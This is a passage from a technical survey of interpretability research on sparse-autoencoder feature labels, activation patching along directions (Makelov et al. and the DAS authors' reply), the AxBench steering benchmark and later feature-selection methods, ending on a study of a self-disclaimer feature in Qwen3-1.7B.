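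Some paraphrases also seem to have removed the reasoning along with the wording. One top example multiplies 63 by 400 in two steps, while the paraphrase that appears to correspond to it only remarks that such tricks make multiplication faster, so a reasoning feature arguably shouldn't activate on it. The false positives are more convincing evidence against the names, because packing plates clearly isn't the kind of reasoning people meant when they named these features.

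### Steering the top three candidates

Ma and colleagues also turned up the three highest-ranked features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B, at twice each feature's maximum activation. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Feature turned up | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
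| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues call these changes minimal in their abstract, which is wrong for features 1053 and 0. Steering with either one lowered the model's GPQA score below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer. No feature improved accuracy, but turning up a real reasoning feature too far could have the same result. The experiment covered one strength and no ablations, so it is weak evidence for or against the names. Ma and colleagues treat it as supplementary and say that steering performance is not a reliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

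### Why sparsity can favour a cue over the behaviour

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this problem. Suppose that activations on reasoning text have two parts. One is a stable cue, such as the word "wait", with its own direction $v_1$. The other varies with how the reasoning is phrased and divided into steps, and is spread over many directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ directions at right angles to $v_1$, with an average squared length of 1. Assume the SAE already has a feature for every one of these directions. It then chooses activations $z_i$ to minimise the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. Because the directions are at right angles, it can treat each coordinate $x_i$ of $h$ separately, and the best choice is

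$$z_i = \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)$$

The penalty therefore shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100 directions for the varying part, the cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.75, so the SAE keeps 56% of the cue's squared length. The varying part has the same average squared length, but each of its coordinates is typically only about 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.25. Only about one in 80 survives, and the SAE keeps roughly 0.2% of this part's squared length. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features.

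This differs from absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one, because here the SAE drops most of the varying part and no other feature takes over. The argument explains how a feature can separate reasoning from other text while responding only to "wait", but it assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as the cue. The theory also describes only how a finished dictionary encodes an activation, not which features training would produce. It plausibly explains the experimental results but isn't independent evidence that reasoning features don't exist.

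### Better labels and missing features

If wrong names come from careless labelling, harder tests should improve them. Labelling pipelines often test a label against randomly chosen passages, which is too easy a test. The label "coffee" will look precise if none of the other passages mentions anything similar. EleutherAI, a research group that develops labelling software, calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision and suggests drawing harder ones from features with similar decoder directions.

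Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, build such tests into labelling. They look for sentences that closely resemble a feature's active examples but don't activate it, which reveals labels that are too broad. They also allow labels with several components, for features that respond to several things, and refine the labels through a branching search. They report that both changes improve the explanations, and that the closer counterexamples expose biases in existing methods. *SAGE* (2025) takes a similar approach with an AI agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results. It reports more accurate labels than earlier methods.

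*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction, without collecting examples of when the feature fires. That might produce better names for steering. But the encoder determines when a feature fires, so a description of the decoder could still miss that a coffee feature also responds to coffins.

There may be a limit to what better labelling can achieve. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on LessWrong, compared labels from an AI agent with those from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library, and from human interpretability researchers who could test prompts and steer the model. The agent's labels scored 82%, Delphi's 84% and the researchers' only 58%. The post treats this as weak evidence that the features themselves, rather than the labelling method, may limit the scores. The scoring could also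 be at fault, since Chen's rule did well without reading any labels, and it would be surprising if experts with more tools understood the features so much less well.

Whether a new label solves the problem depends on what the person was looking for. Renaming the layer 29 feature "words beginning with coff" makes the name accurate, and someone interested in coffee can use feature 9463 instead. Renaming feature 1123 "first-person accounts of a procedure" also improves the label, but it shows that the search hadn't found a feature for reasoning.

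This result doesn't show that the dictionary lacks reasoning features. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning might be spread across many features, or that a feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. The candidate features also depended heavily on the text used to select them. Across six layers of the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features from mathematical reasoning and the top 100 from general reasoning shared only 11 to 32 features.

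Comparing reasoning with web pages is likely to select features that respond to style. A better comparison would use text in the same style but without reasoning, such as the passages about packing plates and filtering water. Features for first-person planning would then fire on both sets of text and drop out of the ranking. If that search also found no reasoning feature, it would be much stronger evidence that no single feature in the dictionary represents reasoning.

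## How activation patching can credit a direction the model does not use

In *activation patching*, an experimenter copies part of a model's internal activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another. This looks like a stricter test than steering because it uses only values that the model has computed. If the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" after receiving activity from "The Eiffel Tower is in", the copied part seems to hold the location. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that copying activity along a single direction can change the answer in this way even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction.

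### A network with three hidden units

To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, the experimenter changes how far the activation $h$ extends along $v$ to match the other run's activation $h'$, and leaves everything else alone:

$$h^{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Makelov and colleagues' toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units from it, and combines them into an output:

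$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first unit is *disconnected*, meaning the output does not depend on it. The second is *dormant*, meaning the output depends on it but its value is zero for every input. The third carries $x$ to the output.

Now patch from an input $x'$ into a run on $x$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations extend $x'/\sqrt{2}$ and $x/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds

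$$\frac{x' - x}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = \left(\frac{x'-x}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ 0\right)$$

The patched units and the output are then

$$h^{\text{patched}} = \left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad y = 2 \cdot \frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$$

With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, patching changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The patched output matches the network's output for an input of 5, even though the third unit still holds 1.

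The direction varies with the input because of the first unit, and it affects the output because of the second. Patching either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, because the first does not affect the output and the second is zero in both runs. Patching both units with their values from the other run gives (5, 0, 1), and the output still stays at 1.

Ablation doesn't expose the problem either. Removing the component along $v$ from (5, 0, 5) leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output drops to 0, as if the direction were essential. This happens because ablating $v$ here is the same as patching it from an input of zero.

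### A direction for name position in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on a task called *indirect object identification*. Given a prompt such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues had earlier traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads read the signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing.

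This MLP is a good place to look for disconnected directions. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. The researchers searched both the MLP and the residual stream after layer 8 with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's output as intended. They then tested the two directions on names, places, objects and sentence templates that they had not used to find them.

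The table shows the average percentage fall in the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, and how often the model then predicted the wrong name. A fall of 100% roughly means that the two logits are equal.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in the logit gap | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
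| The MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The residual stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the toy network. Patching it closes nearly half the gap, but patching the whole MLP slightly widens the gap, and most of the direction's effect disappears when the part that doesn't affect the MLP's output is removed. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect in a similar test. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from all later components, so the researchers instead removed the part of the direction that three of the name-copying heads don't read. They also found that the heads known to write the position signal were the only ones whose contribution to this direction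 depended on the order of the names.

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers ran a second MLP, with random weights, alongside the real one. They trained a direction on the random MLP's activity, measured how patching along it changed that MLP's output, and added the change to the real MLP's output. This direction had an even stronger effect than the original direction, although a random MLP can't have learned anything about names. The activity of an MLP that reads the residual stream will vary with the position signal, and some direction in that activity will write to where later heads read the signal. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

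### Changing facts without finding them

The second setting was factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. The researchers took 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, covering eight relations. For each pair, they used DAS to look for an MLP direction that, when patched, would make the model give one fact's answer to the other's prompt. Patching these directions often worked, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP activation instead.

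They then connected this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention on one direction closely approximated ROME's edits. They scored the intervention by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, with 1 meaning certainty. Without the disconnected part, every score was below 0.001. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. The edit may create a new route to the new answer, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the old one.

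Makelov and colleagues recommend running methods such as DAS on bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and checking more than whether the output changes. For their own checks, they removed the disconnected part of the direction, patched the whole component, and looked at which parts of the model write to the direction and read from it.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect real facts about how networks represent information. They also use the toy network to argue that the test for disconnected parts would reject good explanations.

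The obvious direction for the toy network to use is its third unit, (0, 0, 1). But the output doesn't change along (0, −1, 2) either, since $2 \cdot (-1) + 2 = 0$, so the third unit's direction also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector from 5 into 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the loss even larger, but the rescaled vector gives the full output of 5. Because the toy network's output depends on only one direction, removing the disconnected part of the diagonal and rescaling the rest produces the same vector as the third unit. Both therefore pass, and the test can't separate them, though it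 gave clearly different results for the two directions in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also find the experimental evidence weak. GPT-2 Small gets about 92% of the name prompts right, so they consider a direction that switches 4.2% of the answers a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit gap can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to a task, so one can matter without switching the answer. Both points are reasonable, but someone who judged the MLP direction by how often it switched the answer would probably not have been misled.

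The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer. Wu and colleagues say DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. The experiment still shows that a patch can change the model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, but a researcher who tested the direction on other facts might have discovered the problem.

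The two groups agree on much of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### Two meanings of "used"

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a direction. Makelov and colleagues require the direction to carry the information when the model runs normally. Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it predicts what happens when someone changes the model's activations, so they count a direction as part of the model's causal structure if changing it produces the effect.

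The toy network supports Wu and colleagues' argument more than it may seem to. If we rotate the axes used to describe its hidden layer, the diagonal takes the role that the third unit had, and of the other two axes, one is disconnected and the other dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and call the distinction in the toy network artificial. Wu and colleagues conclude that several explanations of the same network can be correct at once.

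In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activity with the residual stream, which is a separate part of the model. Makelov and colleagues can't rule out that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the position signal and normally cancel, but they think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel so exactly in layer after layer. The experiment with random weights is also evidence against this. Their view therefore seems to better explain how GPT-2 ordinarily solves the task, though the reply is right that the direction gives true information about what the model would do if it were changed.

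Later work implies that the answer depends on which claim the patch is meant to support. Christopher Potts, another author of the reply, co-wrote *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025). The paper shows that patches can activate *hidden pathways*, which are inactive on natural inputs, even without a trained direction. In one small example, the researchers add the average difference between two classes to inputs from the second class. The network then assigns them to the first class, but for one of the two inputs it does so through a unit that is inactive on every natural example. The result supports the claim that the patch changes the classification, but not that the network normally classifies inputs this way.

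### Comparing a direction with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure how much of a direction's effect the network itself produces. They compare the direction's effect with that of copying the whole state at the same place from the other run, because this copying involves no training. In six small models, DAS directions had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the directions changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small.

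The excess comes largely from the usual DAS training objective, which rewards a larger effect and so favours directions that leave out whatever would counteract the change in the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction is the one the model uses. But comparing effect sizes can't settle the matter on its own. Copying all three units of the toy network changes the output to $x'$, exactly as the diagonal does, so the diagonal has no excess. The residual stream direction that passed Makelov and colleagues' checks has an excess, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

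### What this means for a named feature

When steering with a feature produces the effect its name suggests, we know that the feature's direction can produce that effect, but we need a further test to show that the model ordinarily uses that direction.

SAE features should have this problem less often than DAS directions because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations that the model produces. In the toy network, every activation for a positive input lies along (1, 0, 1), so reconstructing them would not require an SAE to learn the diagonal. A feature found in an MLP's hidden activations needs more checking than one from the residual stream, because the hidden activations have many disconnected dimensions.

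Steering beyond a feature's normal range removes some of this protection. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a steering vector that achieved 82% of the effect of a successful patch across all layers in a Llama model. The direction in which the activations naturally changed had no such effect, even when scaled to the steering vector's length. Steering at the size of the natural change also did almost nothing.

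Clamping the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at three times its maximum made the model report a nonexistent error. To test whether Sonnet ordinarily uses this feature, one could run it on matched programs with and without a bug and copy only the feature's normal value from one run to the other. If this changes the answer, one would then check whether the parts of the model that detect the bug write to the feature's direction, and whether the parts that produce the error message read from it. If only the extreme value changes the answer, an engineer can use the feature to make Sonnet report errors, but has no reason to expect that removing it would stop Sonnet from detecting them.

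## Choosing features by name on the AxBench steering benchmark

Ronge and colleagues found features that don't do what their labels suggest, but they didn't estimate how common such features are. That requires testing many features on the same prompts and scoring the results in the same way. *AxBench* (Zhengxuan Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that does this to compare methods of steering a language model towards a given concept. Steering with features chosen by name scored far below simply asking the model to include the concept. Later papers disagree about whether the low scores were due to the labels, the selection of features or the SAEs themselves.

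### How AxBench scores a named feature

AxBench takes its concepts from SAE labels. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, it pairs 1,000 concepts with features from layers 20 and 31, and each concept is the feature's label on Neuronpedia. To steer with the SAE, the researchers turned up the feature with that label, so the SAE's score directly reflects how well features produce the concepts they are named for. The competing methods try to produce the same concepts, and most of them also learn from example texts.

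The steered model responds to ordinary instructions, and a version of GPT-4o rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept ($C$), whether it follows the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same ratings, amplified an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. That answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a harmonic mean of 1.5. With a "China" feature amplified, the model recommended Beijing when asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. That answer got 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 0, although an ordinary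 average would have given it 1. The harmonic mean keeps a method from scoring well by forcing the concept into every answer and ignoring the question, but it also means that a correctly named feature can score 0.

The table shows the main AxBench results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: a language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
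| LoReFT: trains a small edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1: trains a direction to both detect the concept and steer | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA: trains a small addition to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means: average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

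Any answer without a rating of 0 scores at least 1, so an average of 0.191 means that at least about 81% of the answers steered by SAE features got one or more ratings of 0. More than half of the answers from prompting got none.

AxBench attributes part of the SAE's shortfall to bad labels, but they can't explain all of it. At layer 31, difference-in-means did hardly better than the SAE, even though it relies on examples of the concept and not on feature labels. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept, instead of choosing by label, didn't help.

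### Features that detect a word and features that write it

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that most of the gap comes from choosing features by what makes them fire. It distinguishes *input features*, which mainly detect patterns in the text the model reads, from *output features*, which mainly make the model more likely to write certain words.

They give every feature a score for each role. Both scores use the logit lens to find $L$, the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 passages on which the feature fires strongly and collect the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is this set of tokens, the input score is the share of them that the direction also promotes:

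$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up strongly. They then find the token in $L$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compare it with the same measure for the unsteered model:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

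Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If turning up a feature makes "hair" the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.8, and "hair" was very unlikely before, the output score is about 0.8. The test needs no examples of the concept. It takes only one run of the model per feature because the unsteered value is close to zero.

Feature 9508 in layer 8 is an input feature. It fires on "primary", and its top five logit lens tokens are all versions of that word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it on the prompt "She saw a", the model wrote about a woman in black clothes at low strength and a teacher at medium strength. At high strength it mostly repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". Feature 8827 in layer 22 is an output feature, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength,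 it made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was "a mess". At a higher strength, the model just repeated "hair".

"Primary" is a good name for what feature 9508 detects, but not for what it makes the model write. The invented coffee feature, which made the model write about shops, had the same problem. The mismatch is harder to catch here because the logit lens would have confirmed the name. The change from "primary" to "school" apparently happens in later layers.

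Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 random features from all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. This fits earlier evidence that early layers mostly analyse the text and late layers mostly determine the next word.

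Next-token prediction also makes it hard for one feature to both fire on a word and promote it, because a word seldom follows itself. A feature that helps the model write "hair" should fire on the words before it, such as "her", while a feature that fires on "hair" is more useful if it promotes whatever comes next. The few features with high scores for both often promoted a following word. One whose top logit lens token was "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "missions" made it write "statement".

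### What filtering by output score changed

Arad and colleagues then repeated the SAE part of AxBench, dropping features whose output score fell below a threshold:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Even without a filter, these scores are much higher than AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues suggest the gap may arise because they sampled different instructions, as the AxBench researchers didn't release theirs, or because ratings by a language model are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and took some of their instructions from other collections.

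Arad and colleagues also calculated scores differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings and then averages the results, while they averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives both answers 0, so the final score is 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it, so it could account for much of the difference between the two baselines.

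The filtered SAEs are therefore most fairly compared with their own unfiltered scores, which filtering multiplied by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to AxBench's lower scores. At layer 20, the filtered SAE reached 87% of ReFT-r1's score and about half of prompting's. The paper's figure of 90.7% of the best method's score is the SAE's ratio to LoRA's 0.602.

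Filtering out a feature also removes its concept, so the filtered SAE only had to steer towards concepts whose features passed, while the other methods had to steer towards every concept. The paper doesn't report how many passed. In the random sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. An engineer whose concept belongs to a rejected feature learns not to use that feature but doesn't get a better one.

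The output score doesn't take the label into account either. A high score shows that the feature promotes some set of words, but someone still has to check that those words match its name. The AxBench judge rated answers against the labels, so the rise on that benchmark suggests that names and effects agree more often among the features that pass.

### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

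If well-labelled features steered better, people could use label scores to decide which features to trust. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more accurate labels steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. They measured each SAE's interpretability as the average accuracy of its labels in a detection test with 14 new passages per feature, and measured steering with AxBench's ratings.

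This interpretability score is lenient. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so if a feature doesn't activate on any of those ten, a judge that always answers "none" is right 71% of the time.

Wang and colleagues compared the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. It was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and close to zero among the least sparse, which had about 820.

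These numbers concern averages over whole dictionaries. They don't show whether the better-labelled features within one dictionary steer better, which matters more to someone choosing a feature from an SAE they already have.

Wang and colleagues also proposed their own way of selecting features. They turn a feature up and measure how much the probability of the most likely next token changes, whatever that token is. On Gemma 2 9B, the steering score was 0.142 without selection, 0.255 with the output score and 0.289 with the new measure. The improvement from 0.142 to 0.255 supports Arad and colleagues, since it is similar to theirs when the harmonic mean is taken for each answer. But Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which exaggerates the benefit of selection. They also report an average gain of 52.5% over the output score,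 which is larger than the gains calculated from their mean scores, which range from 13% to 41% depending on the model.

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.069) between an SAE's interpretability and the *percentage by which selection improved* its steering, so interpretability doesn't predict how much selection will help. This doesn't show that the correlation between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection, which is their most striking claim and one they repeat in the abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. Suppose selection doubles one SAE's steering score from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more interpretable one's from 0.2 to 0.4. The percentage gain is the same for both, and so unrelated to interpretability, but the more interpretable SAE still steers twice as well. To find out whether interpretability matters among the best steering features,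 one would have to correlate it with their steering scores.

### Labels taken from forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with tags that people had given to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature fired, and predicted that the post had a certain tag if this share passed a threshold. They scored the match between feature and tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. A feature might be labeled "baseball" or "dinosaur".

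They tested these features on two layers of Gemma 2 9B with posts from 11 forums. For several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better, and it also did better with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, unsurprisingly, because a model can work "baseball" into an answer more easily than "discussions about differing perspectives and values in relationships", a real Neuronpedia label. The concepts were different from AxBench's and apparently easier, so the comparison with LoRA's old score favors the SAE. But on the concept rating alone, the features came close to prompting, so their names mostly predicted what they did.

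The researchers then removed the output score and selected features only by how well their firing matched a tag. Steering became only modestly worse. They also tested the selected features under their original Neuronpedia labels. Even when selected without the output score, these features did better than random features, each tested under its own label.

This is surprising if, as Arad and colleagues conclude, the text that activates a feature is a poor predictor of how well it steers. The two results may differ because the features involved fire in different ways. A feature that fires throughout a post about baseball follows a topic, and the next words are likely to be on the same topic, so the feature could usefully both detect and promote it. Feature 9508 follows a single word, and the next word is rarely the same one. The input score measures whether a feature fires on the same tokens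 that it promotes, so it favours features that follow a single word. The score doesn't show whether a feature's label is right.

These results warrant caution because Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the procedure by looking at steering results, although they left one layer and four forums out of the tuning. The procedure also failed on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, the collection of SAEs in which Ronge and colleagues found the coffee feature that fires on "coffin". But the judge gave 0 for the concept when a "cavalry" feature made the model write about a horse, and when a "Spain" feature made it write a comment in Spanish. Some correct names therefore probably scored too low, here and in AxBench.

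### Looking for the named feature in vectors that steer well

One can also start with a vector that steers towards a concept and check whether it contains the feature named for that concept. Shukla did this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026) for 950 concepts from AxBench and a security benchmark. Shukla made steering vectors with four methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B and used SAEs to break each vector down into features. The feature matching the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance for any combination of method and layer.

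Vectors computed directly from activations overlapped with SAE features, but mostly with those for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on the model's behaviour and were nearly at right angles to the features named for their concepts.

This is strong evidence that steering along the feature named for a concept is usually not the most effective way to produce it. It is weaker evidence about what the model normally uses. *DAS* directions can work by a route that is inactive in ordinary runs, and trained steering vectors may do the same. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* also proves that behaviour alone can't identify a unique steering vector, and reports that vectors changed in a direction perpendicular to the original kept 95–100% of its effect. A vector could therefore fail to align with a correctly named feature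 because it is one of many that work.

The concept may also be spread over several features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that rank features by how differently they fire on good and bad examples, then steer with a hundred or more at once. They argue that feature splitting leaves some useful features ranked low. Their method takes the highest-ranked features and adds others with similar decoder directions, giving less weight to the less similar ones.

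In one test on Llama 2 7B, this raised the rate at which steering made the model's text non-toxic from 80.8% to 85.3%. Most improvements on that model and Gemma 2 2B were under two percentage points. Similarity seems to matter, because adding random features from the same pool instead did worse than the original ranking in the one test that included this comparison. But Liu and colleagues didn't use AxBench, and they didn't steer with the neighbours one at a time, so the study doesn't show that each of them is effective.

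The labels of the features in that study are also revealing. These are the five that one ranking put first for making Gemma 2 2B less toxic:

| Rank | Neuronpedia label, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Creativity and personal expression in arts and design |
| 2 | Differing perspectives and values in relationships |
| 3 | Medical test results |
| 4 | Strong frustration or anger |
| 5 | Vulgar expressions about sexual activity |

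A person searching the labels for toxicity would probably have found the last two. The other three may have wrong or incomplete labels, or they may have ranked highly because the toxic and non-toxic examples differed in other ways.

### How much to blame labels, selection and SAEs

The way features were selected seems to have been the largest problem that people can fix without training a new SAE. With the same SAEs and labels, Arad and colleagues nearly doubled the score at one layer and raised it by about a fifth at the other. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit from the output score, and Jørgensen and Hansen got better results from features that follow a topic. Two papers from May 2026 suggest that practice is moving away from choosing by label. *Qwen-Scope*, which describes SAEs for the Qwen models, uses contrastive selection to find steering features, and *Towards Steering without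 Sacrifice* recommends output features, citing Arad and colleagues. Contrastive selection can still pick out features for style or wording, as Ma and colleagues found when they studied reasoning features.

The labels probably explain less of the failure. In AxBench, the features that best detected the concepts in labelled examples steered no better than those with matching labels, so describing more accurately when features fire would not have been enough. Labels that described how a feature changes the model's output might have helped more. Jørgensen and Hansen's features scored well under their new labels, but those labels also made prompting easier, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the labels being more accurate rather than simpler.

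The SAEs limit which concepts are available. Both successful attempts could skip concepts. Arad and colleagues dropped those whose features failed the filter, and Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each forum. When the AxBench researchers also chose features by detection but had to find one for every concept, they scored 0.186. Some of the remaining gap isn't specific to SAEs, since difference-in-means also did poorly and no method came close to prompting.

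These results are more encouraging for someone who can choose among many features and test them first than for someone with a particular concept in mind. If an engineer wants to control deception, the success of features for baseball or dinosaurs is little reason to expect that a feature for deception will work.

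## A self-disclaimer feature whose effect changes with dose and context

AxBench gives each feature a single steering score. But a feature may have different effects at different strengths or on different prompts, so a name checked with one steering run may be right only for that run. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked for such changes by steering with the same features at several strengths, alone and in combination.

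### A grid of strengths and combinations

They scaled each decoder direction to length 1 and steered at every token. At each strength, they tested one feature alone, three features together, and random directions that disturb the model about as much. People who check a label by steering usually test only one of these combinations, a single feature at a single strength.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, and an SAE with about 32,000 features from the Qwen-Scope collection. When asked what fascinates it, the model nearly always draws on a few words such as "consciousness", "existence" and "meaning". The researchers ranked features by how much more active they were on these introspective answers than on practical ones, such as recipes. They then labelled each top feature based on the answers where it was most active. They called one "AI self-disclaimer" because those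 answers often began with the model denying that it has personal thoughts or emotions.

### Turning the disclaimer feature up and down

To test this label, the researchers asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each question at every steering strength. In the table, variety is the share of distinct words in an answer, relative to the share in unsteered answers. An answer counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and more than 60% of its words are distinct.

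| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Variety | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
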